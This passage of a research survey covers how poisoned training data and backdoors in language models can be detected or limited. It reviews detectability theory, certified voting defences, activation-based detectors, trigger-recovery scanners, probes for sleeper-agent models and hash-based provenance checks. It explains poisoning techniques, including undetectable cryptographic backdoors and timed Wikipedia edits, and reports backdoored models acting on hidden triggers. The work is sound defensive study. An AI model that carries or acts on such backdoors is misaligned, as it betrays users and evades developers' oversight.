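At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the filter would also remove ten million clean documents from a corpus of one billion. A developer could perhaps accept that loss, but could not check the flagged documents by hand. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned.

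The value of *k* comes from one simple attack on models that had only been pretrained. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor needed far more than 250 documents, so a filter could miss more of them and still stop the attack. If 10,000 poisoned documents were harmless, for example, a filter with 60 percent recall would be enough against 25,000. For a belief shift there may be no safe number, since each extra document could move the model a little further.

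### Planted patterns and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued that no filter can recognize backdoors in general without assumptions about the attack or about clean data. They worked with image classifiers, in which a backdoor makes the model give a wrong label. In one experiment they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats. Each altered photograph was a believable picture of a cat in a hat, still correctly labeled, but the trained model leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

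An attacker may not have to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball" by adding a small picture of one to an unrelated photograph. The model had learned this response from genuine images.

Two identical collections of photographs could both contain many cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because the owners like dressing up their cats. A detector given only the photographs must classify both collections the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. It can do better only with information about how common such hats are in clean data or how attackers choose their triggers. Statisticians who remove outliers often have such information, for instance that clean measurements follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs or web text.

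Web text has natural triggers too. Designers fill unfinished pages with a scrambled Latin passage that starts "lorem ipsum", so a language model learns to follow those two words with near-nonsense. A backdoor planted to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase has much the same structure.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore looked for the assumptions behind existing defences, and found that each one can fail.

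| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The attacker uses something like the hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
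| Every useful pattern appears in more examples than the attacker can add | Many useful patterns in real data are rare |

They then proposed an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let *g*(*j*) be the model's average score on examples with a given pattern when *j* training examples contain it. The pattern's strength is the effect of adding one more:

*s*(*j*) = *g*(*j* + 1) − *g*(*j*)

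A trigger does nothing before the poisoning and works reliably afterwards, so at some point adding poisoned examples must have had a large effect. If a natural pattern that appeared equally often had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if this assumption holds, and a simple formula can predict the effect of each training example accurately enough, an exhaustive search will find exactly the poisoned examples. That search is too slow in practice, so they used an approximation. For each of eight experiments, they trained 100,000 small models on random parts of an image collection, then usually removed the 10 percent of images that looked most suspicious. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger, which had been as low as 11 percent, rose to between 83 and 85 percent in all eight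 experiments.

The assumption failed in one experiment, in which 5 percent of the images were poisoned. Even a random half of the collection contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller samples solved the problem, but the researchers noticed it because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a developer would not know.

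No developer could train 100,000 large language models to check one corpus. Removing a tenth of the data when only 1.5 percent is poisoned also means a false positive rate of at least 8.6 percent, or about 86 million of every billion clean documents. The assumption also looks doubtful for web text, which is full of licence notices and templates whose opening words almost completely determine what follows.

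### No detector for every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalized this difficulty in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, a coin toss decides whether an attacker poisons a dataset, and a detector has to determine whether it was poisoned. The detector is given the exact probability of every possible clean example, which no real developer knows. Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

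With a finite number of possible examples, |*X*|, detection becomes possible once the dataset is large enough. When |*X*| is very large, their lower bound on the number of training examples is approximately:

*N* ≥ √(*β* × |*X*| × ln(1/2*α*))

Here *α* is the error rate the defender will accept, and *β* sets how much clean and poisoned data may overlap. Intuitively, the square root arises because an attacker can draw poison from a secret subset of plausible examples, and the defender can detect this only when examples from that subset begin to repeat.

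With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.001, a detector for small pictures of handwritten digits would need at least 10^942 pictures. For 100-token passages from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same formula gives more than 10^233 passages. Olmo 3's pretraining mix was drawn from a pool of about 10^10 documents.

These numbers are for the worst case, in which one detector has to handle every possible attack. Real attackers must write text that changes a model in a way that serves their purpose, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work against particular kinds of attack. A developer should therefore ask which attacks a detector was built for. Pichler and colleagues also criticise the testing of almost all published defences, which was done only on backdoored models and didn't report how often the defences would flag clean models by mistake.

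Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They proved that, under their definition of an attack, effectively poisoning a dataset makes the attack detectable. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they rely on the idea that poison must have an effect to work. Their result need not contradict that of Pichler and colleagues, who give the attacker more freedom and don't require the poison to achieve anything. A developer who knows that a dataset differs from a clean one still has to find the documents responsible.

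### Guarantees that need no detector

Certified defences guarantee that up to a certain number of poisoned examples, whatever they contain, cannot change a given prediction, so they don't need to recognize the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example never moves the others to a different part.

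Suppose eleven such models classify an email, and eight vote "spam" while three vote "not spam". One poisoned example lands in one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case that model switches sides, which narrows the lead by two votes. After two poisoned examples the result could be 6 to 5, and the answer is still "spam". A third could make it 5 to 6. The prediction is therefore certified against two poisoned examples, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. In general, and leaving aside the rule for ties:

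examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

The guarantee also covers inputs containing a trigger, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections. The table's last column gives the number of added or deleted images at which half of the test pictures were still both correctly classified and certified.

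| Images | Training set | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More models allow a bigger lead, but each one learns from less data. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were still accurate as a group. For photographs, going from 50 models to 250 lowered accuracy and weakened the guarantee.

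This trade-off would be far worse for a large language model. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents could not change the leading answer, that answer would need a margin of about 501 votes, so a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing ten trillion tokens among them leaves about 20 billion each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Every answer would also require running all 501 models.

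Splitting the data would hurt rare knowledge most. A fact that appears in 100 documents can be in the training data of at most 100 of the 501 models. The vote protects against 100 false documents by limiting the influence of any 100 documents, including true ones.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the most poisoned examples a dataset can tolerate is about its size divided by the number of clean examples a learner needs to get an answer right. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible.

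Free text creates a further complication because each word a model writes affects all the words after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) produced the first certificates for generated text by having models vote on each token or on whole phrases. They certify either that the text won't change at all or that it won't turn into a specified harmful text. The second guarantee is often more useful because even a harmless rewording violates the first.

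In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the system issue a different valid tool command. The copies chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before this training. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require the same amount of computation.

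Certificates for ordinary conversation were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on examples of preferred answers. Simple voting guaranteed that one corrupted example could not change about the first six tokens, on average, but with nine corrupted examples the guarantee covered less than one token. Voting protected against an actual attack better than the proofs guaranteed. In the most vulnerable case, with a tenth of the preference data poisoned, it cut the attack's success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 percent.

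All the copies in these tests started from the same pretrained model, so the certificates apply only to poison in the later training data. If that shared model already had a backdoor, all 500 copies could vote for the attacker's answer.

### Limiting the damage after filtering

An older approach accepts that some poison will pass the filter, and calculates how much harm it can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied simple classifiers that sort examples into two classes. The defender first discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, then trains on the rest. Poison has to look fairly typical to get through, which limits how far it can pull the model. Steinhardt and colleagues express the worst case as:

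worst test loss ≲ max over *P* of min over *θ* of (1/*n*) × *L*(*θ*; *C* ∪ *P*)

*C* is the set of *n* clean examples, and *P* is any set of poisoned examples that passes the filter and fits the attacker's budget. *L* is the total training error of a model *θ*. The attacker chooses *P* to make this error as large as possible, and the defender then trains the best model available. The bound is approximate because it assumes the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data and that discarding unusual clean examples has little effect.

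The protection this gives depends on the data. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, an attacker who added 30 percent poison could not, under the bound, push the error rate above 7 percent. For film reviews, adding only 3 percent poison raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent. Text has many features that barely matter to the task, which gives an attacker more room to build harmful examples that still look typical.

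Those results assume that the defender knows the true centre of each class. When the defender estimated the centres from poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and 30 percent poison raised the error rate on the digits to 40 percent. Developers who train a quality filter on web text could face a similar problem, because an attacker may have influenced the examples that define good text.

The bound also limits only the average error. A backdoor that affects one input in a million hardly changes the average, so a model could meet the bound and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears. Levine and Feizi's certificates apply to individual predictions, which makes them better suited to defending against backdoors.

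### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The most pessimistic result in this field concerns a dishonest supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, gets it approved.

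The first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model. An application with a valid signature hidden in its details gets the answer the supplier wants, and all others get the normal answer. Someone who can only submit applications and look at the results has no practical way to find one that triggers the backdoor.

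The second construction works even if the bank can inspect the model's parameters and all the training data. The supplier trains on clean data with the agreed method, but tampers with the random numbers that set the model's starting state. For simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, as long as certain mathematical problems used in modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, again with an attacker who controls the training.

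Someone who only posts web pages can't add a signature checker or choose the random numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that an outsider could plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier work had found statistical traces of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no poisoning attack has been proven to evade every efficient detector.

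Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, went further and proved that poisoning can't achieve this secrecy if the model learns the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels on training examples. The rule could be as simple as a single fixed word, but an attacker might prefer one with endless valid triggers, so that blocking those already seen would be useless. In either case, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

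Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on the number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models recognized the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The poisoned models memorized most of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones.

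This result only helps a developer who already has examples of the backdoor activating, perhaps from an incident or a deliberate search. An attacker can make triggers rare enough that nobody comes across one. The proof doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key instead of relying on the labels. Web documents have no separate labels, so applying the result to pretraining would require a further argument.

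### The same words, planted or sincere

All this theory assumes that each example is either clean or poisoned. Recent mathematical work on text generation makes the assumption explicit. In its basic game, an adversary reveals strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and a generator must eventually produce only new strings from that language. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) lets the adversary mix in a finite number of strings from outside the language, and proves that this makes one version of the task strictly harder. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) allows infinitely many, but notes that generation is then possible only if the adversary is limited in some way, such as by a cap on the share of outside strings. In both papers, a string counts as contamination if it doesn't belong to the language.

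Web text has no such definition. One person might have posted the false claim about arson arrests in Australia because they believed it, and another to mislead people. If they used the same words, a model would learn the same thing from both posts. Pichler and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory, since detection is plainly impossible when clean and poisoned data have the same distribution.

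A detector's reported accuracy therefore depends on how its makers label sincere errors. If they count the honest post as clean, a filter that removes both posts has made a false positive, but if they count it as poison, the filter has to find every falsehood in the corpus. A developer may be willing to remove false claims regardless of motive, but that requires judging what is true, and some planted text contains no false claim. A carmaker's agent and a satisfied customer can post the same praise for a car. If the agent posts it a thousand times under different names, each post may still look genuine, and the only sign of the campaign is a pattern across the posts.

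## How detection methods have performed in tests

Theory rules out a detector that catches every attack, but a developer may only need to catch the likely ones. Detectors can examine the documents before training, the model's internal activity after it has trained on them, the finished model, or its answers to users.

### Filters, pattern searches and reviewers

A perplexity filter scores each document with a trusted language model and removes those the model predicts too poorly. This should work well against Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, because each of their poisoned documents contained 400 to 900 random tokens.

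*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters on poisoned documents that read like a jumble of unrelated words. A quality classifier from the chipmaker NVIDIA rated every one as low quality, but the team did not report how many clean documents it would also reject, so its false positive rate is unknown. The team also recommends a perplexity filter and measured an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poisoned documents. On the usual scale, that would indicate fairly predictable text, so the figure may be a logarithm, which would make the perplexity about 5,400. Without a figure for clean text, it is hard to tell how well this filter would work.

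Such filters are likely to fail when the poison reads like normal writing. In agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, some documents demonstrated the planted behaviour through imitation conversations with an assistant. These included speaker markers, which a filter could search for. Other documents stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, which Hu and colleagues argue gives a filter much less to detect. With the natural cue, the prose documents had a success rate of 92.7 percent on the largest agent, compared with 3.2 percent for the conversations.

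Developers can also search for phrases that recur across otherwise unrelated documents. An attacker usually has to repeat a fixed trigger to teach it to a model, so 250 poisoned documents would share at least one string. But millions of clean pages share the same cookie notice or software licence, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which repeated strings are suspicious. The search is more useful after an incident, when investigators know what to look for. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to show where a model's words come from rather than to detect poisoning, but it can match a model's output to identical passages in several trillion tokens of training text within seconds.

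A language model could review each document and judge whether it seems designed to manipulate a model. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a reviewer as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A smaller reviewer would need less but might miss more poison. Even a good reviewer would struggle to detect a campaign of plausible posts if it read them one at a time. There is little published evidence on how well reviewers find poison in a web-scale corpus.

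### A response that never appears in the corpus

Searching for a known trigger or response works only if the corpus contains it. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that a model can learn a response that its training data never includes. They wanted to help a dataset's owner prove that a company had trained a model on it. They chose secret prompts and responses, all random strings of tokens, and left them out of the data. They then created documents that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secrets would.

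The team trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005 percent were poisoned. It then gave each model a secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's likeliest predictions, looking at up to 20 at each step. For a model that had not trained on the poison, the chance for each token would be:

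P(secret token is in the top 20) = 20 ÷ 49,136 ≈ 1 in 2,500

In the main test, which used four secrets of five tokens each, the largest model's match had about a 1 in 10^55 probability of occurring by chance. The model scored about the same as a clean model on standard benchmarks.

An investigator who knew both the trigger and the response could therefore search the whole corpus, find neither, and wrongly conclude that the training data was not responsible. However, an attacker would need to know how the target model splits text into tokens and have enough computing power to train a similar model first. The secret responses were at most ten tokens long, and the team did not test whether they would survive post-training. The quality classifier also rejected every document that carried the hidden secrets.

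Checking what documents mean may not be enough either. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that one model's traits can pass to a related model through generated data that seems unrelated to those traits.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A model may separate poisoned examples from clean ones internally even when a person can't tell them apart. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, before choosing a label. Suppose an attacker adds a small trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". The model learns to rely on the trigger, so the representations of these pictures tend to differ from those of real cat pictures in the same way.

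Brandon Tran and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that looks for this shared difference, which they called a spectral signature:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For every picture with a given label, record the representation *r* and subtract the average for that label, *r̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which these differences vary most.
4. Give each picture a score for how far it lies from the average in that direction.
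5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train the classifier again.

The score is:

score = ((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)²

In tests on small photographs, this method usually reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 1 percent or less. But the developer has to estimate the number of poisoned pictures in advance, because the method removes about one and a half times that many. If the poison is too rare or too similar to clean data, *v* reflects ordinary variation, and unusual clean pictures get the highest scores.

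Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues also introduced in 2018, sorts the representations into groups:

1. Train a classifier and record the representations for one label.
2. Compress each representation to a few numbers.
3. Divide the examples into two groups, so that each one is in the group whose centre is nearer.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned, for instance because it is unusually small, or because a model trained without it gives its members a different label.

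In tests on handwritten digits, this method identified more than 99 percent of examples correctly. However, the third step always produces two groups, even when all the data is clean. If a label covers both sailing boats and ferries, its examples might split naturally into those two groups, so the fourth step has to distinguish such a split from an attack.

Pretraining text has no labels, which makes both methods hard to apply. A developer could group documents by topic instead, but a few hundred poisoned documents among millions would probably have little effect on the main direction of variation or on where the groups divide.

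### Tracing an output back to its sources

Influence methods start with a suspicious output and look for the training documents that made it more likely. The usual estimate is:

influence of document *d* on output *o* ≈ *g*_o · *H*⁻¹ *g*_d

The two *g*s are the gradients of the model's loss on the output and on the document, and *H* describes how the gradients change with the parameters. A high positive value means training on the document made the model more likely to produce the output.

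Calculating the influence of every document in a corpus takes a lot of computation because each document has its own gradient. Google researchers reported in 2024 that they had traced outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters through a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Their method beat earlier influence methods at finding documents that affected the model's predictions. Keyword search was still better at finding passages that stated a given fact, so it may be the better tool for tracing a planted claim.

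Influence methods could be more useful against poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues. They compare gradients rather than words, and the poisoned documents work because their gradients resemble the secret's. This is only a plausible use, since the Google researchers were tracing ordinary facts. Influence methods also need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, so they can't find a backdoor that nobody has activated.

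### Recovering the trigger

A company that downloads a finished model often has no access to its training data, so some detectors work from the model alone. The largest series of tests was TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Its evaluators gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify the backdoored ones. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), explains that finding poisoned data in a corpus was outside the programme's initial scope.

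BAIT, a method that searches for the planted response rather than the trigger, won both of the programme's rounds on large language models. It tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with one particular sequence with unusual confidence, even without the trigger. The report measures success with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. BAIT scored 1.00 in the programme's tests and averaged 0.98 on a larger set of 125 models, where adapted versions of five older methods averaged 0.61.

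The perfect score came from models in which every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all of which had scored perfectly in the original test, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier round on smaller question-answering models. But the result matters for pretraining attacks because their backdoors can be very unreliable. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the rare string produced the planted command in only 1.8 percent of attempts.

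### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that reconstructs the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on their finding that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model picks tokens.
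2. It extracts strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions. A string is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

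A string can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model the team tested, one token of the trigger activated it about half the time. Other models needed a closer match, and the team saw no clear link between a model's size and how close the match had to be.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The team also compared its scanner with BAIT and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

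| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of backdoored models, so the team may have counted its results differently. The comparison also used models that the scanner's developers had mostly backdoored themselves. Still, BAIT did clearly worse than in the TrojAI tests, which suggests that a detector's score depends heavily on who prepares the models.

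The first two steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner need no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which they say is true of the whole scanner. But the last step measured how often similar answers were repeated for one backdoor and the number of security flaws for the other, so a company looking for an unknown backdoor would have to choose what to measure. The scanner also needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

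The tests don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted through web pages. Half of the examples used to fine-tune these models were poisoned with the same trigger, which probably made it easy to memorize. The trigger also came directly after the markers that the scanner uses to prompt the model. Ordinary web pages don't contain those markers, so a model that learned a trigger from such pages might not reproduce it when prompted with them.

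### Triggers with a meaning

Recovering a trigger is harder if it is a situation or a subject rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic premise on a model whose backdoor responded to a certain subject discussed in a certain tone. Only one of the 512 outputs the model produced without a prompt related to the subject, and it lacked the tone needed to activate the backdoor. The test did not use the whole scanner, but the scanner's second step would have had almost no relevant text to use.

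Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew the harmful action, which made the task easier. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Two competitions in 2024 also tested trigger recovery under favourable conditions. One used an image classifier with 16 backdoors, 12 of which the organisers had described to the entrants in advance. Entrants had to produce a recognizable picture of each trigger, and 100 survey participants judged the results by choosing from eight options. The second-placed entry, which Reese and colleagues describe, had recognition rates between 3 and 92 percent for the 12 known triggers. Its average for the four triggers that altered the texture of the whole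 image was 12.5 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

The other competition gave entrants five language models that obeyed harmful requests when a secret string was present. Some of the most successful entrants compared the models with one another to find tokens that training had changed unusually, a comparison that a developer with a single suspect model could not make.

When poisoning shifts a model's beliefs, there is no trigger for a tester to recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about models trained to write insecure code without any special cue. To detect these attacks, a tester has to examine the model's ordinary answers.

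### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts what the model is doing. In TrojAI's language models, probes' success at detecting backdoors depended mainly on how the evaluators had planted them. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These figures come from the best layer of each model, which the evaluators could identify because they knew the triggers.

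*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of those features did not control the response, so finding a sign of the trigger doesn't always show a developer how to turn off the backdoor.

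Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they could build a probe without knowing the trigger, by comparing the model's activity when it answered yes and no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected when the company's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers warned that the way they had planted the backdoors might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

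Such a probe could monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when somebody supplies the trigger. It is less helpful before release because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have those prompts.

### Checking the answers

Alber and colleagues built a checker that examines a medical model's answers without using its training data. It breaks an answer into simple statements, each linking two medical terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. It then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relationships, and flags the answer if it finds no match.

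The checker caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision was about 80 percent, so about one flagged passage in five was harmless. Harmful answers would probably be rarer in normal use than in the test, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

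The checker doesn't have to determine whether an error came from an attacker or from someone who believed it. But its accuracy is limited by its database, so it may flag a correct statement about a new treatment. It also can't check subjects for which no such database exists. A database that could show whether a model unduly favors a particular carmaker, for example, would be difficult to build.

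For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run. An agent with a backdoor still has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger was. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can therefore still limit the damage by requiring a person's approval for risky commands or running the agent in an isolated environment. These measures don't apply to a chatbot that repeats a false claim.

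### How closely the tests resemble web poisoning

Most of these tests used far more poison than an outsider could expect to get into a pretraining corpus.

| Method | Data in the test | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Small photographs | 5 or 10% of one label |
| Activation clustering | Handwritten digits | 10% or more of one label |
| BAIT, on three OpenAI models | 200 fine-tuning examples | 10% |
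| Microsoft's scanner | A few thousand fine-tuning examples | 50% |
| Bouaziz and colleagues' filters | 5 to 10 billion pretraining tokens | Less than 0.005% |

In Souly and colleagues' largest model, by comparison, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Even the lowest rate in the spectral signature tests was about 30,000 times as high. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some count pictures or examples and others count tokens, but that can't explain such a large gap. Such low rates are likely to do the most harm to methods that depend on poison forming a visible group.

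Quality classifiers and exact text searches already run on trillions of tokens, and influence tracing has run on 160 billion. These runs show that the methods are practical on large corpora, but not how much hidden poison they would catch there. *Winter Soldier* tested filters against poison meant for pretraining, but in a much smaller corpus. None of the trigger-recovery tests described here used a language model that had acquired its backdoor during pretraining.

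Many researchers who tested detectors knew what kind of attack to expect. In TrojAI, the teams did not see the final test models, which made the results more credible than those from tests that researchers run on their own backdoors. But Reese and colleagues found that detectors often depended on details of a particular round, such as the learning rate. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental patterns that worked like triggers.

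In an equivalent blind test for training data, the organisers would hide a few hundred poisoned documents in an open corpus and give it to detection teams without revealing the trigger or the attacker's aim. The organisers could then measure each method's recall at a realistic poison rate and count the clean documents it removed.

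## What provenance and curation can and cannot prevent

Some defences work without recognizing poison. A provenance record shows where data came from, who published it and whether it has changed since, so it can reveal a swapped image even if the new one looks harmless. When curating a corpus, developers can leave out the pages where strangers can most easily add text. Each of these practices blocks some ways of poisoning a corpus, but most also exclude some good data.

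### Hash checks

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make another image with the same one. The maker of a dataset of image links can therefore publish a hash of each image alongside its address. The user's software then keeps a downloaded file only if:

H(downloaded image) = H(image the maker saw)

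Someone who buys an expired domain can still make its images disappear from new copies of the dataset, but can't replace them.

Checking image hashes helps only if people do it. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, only FaceScrub and PubFig already came with hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program, and among the six most popular unofficial ones for each dataset, just one verified the hashes. LAION had published hashes of its links and captions, but an attacker who buys a domain can replace the images without changing either.

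After the researchers contacted them, the makers of six datasets added image hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also wrote an option to check hashes in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Three datasets released after the first version of the study still had no hashes when the team revised it.

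The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC-3M, with 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62 percent of the available images. Websites had probably resized or compressed most of these.

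A perceptual hash stays the same after small changes to an image, so using one would keep more of the images that have been slightly altered. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match a perceptual hash, so it offers little protection against deliberate replacement. Distributing the images instead of links would avoid the problem, but the dataset makers chose links because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, which remain.

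The timing of the hash also matters. If the maker calculates it from a later download, any image replaced before that download would pass the check. A fresh crawl of the web has no earlier approved copy to compare with, as CISA and its partner agencies point out in their guidance. Hashes can show that a finished text corpus reached a developer unchanged, but not whether it was already poisoned when it was hashed.

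### Delaying and shuffling snapshots

Vandals can get a false sentence into a Wikipedia snapshot by editing an article shortly before Wikimedia copies it. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, so that a vandal wouldn't know when to edit. If copying takes *T* hours and editors need Δ hours to revert vandalism, then:

share of articles protected ≈ 1 − Δ/*T*

Editors of English Wikipedia typically revert a bad edit in five minutes, but a minority of bad edits last much longer, which raises the average to about 2.5 hours. Spreading the copying of articles over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5 percent of them from a single randomly timed bad edit.

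That leaves about one article in ten exposed. This is higher than the 6.5 percent success rate estimated for the old system, but that estimate was deliberately low. Random order would remove a vandal's advantage of knowing exactly when to edit, but it would protect less well against someone who kept restoring the false sentence from new accounts.

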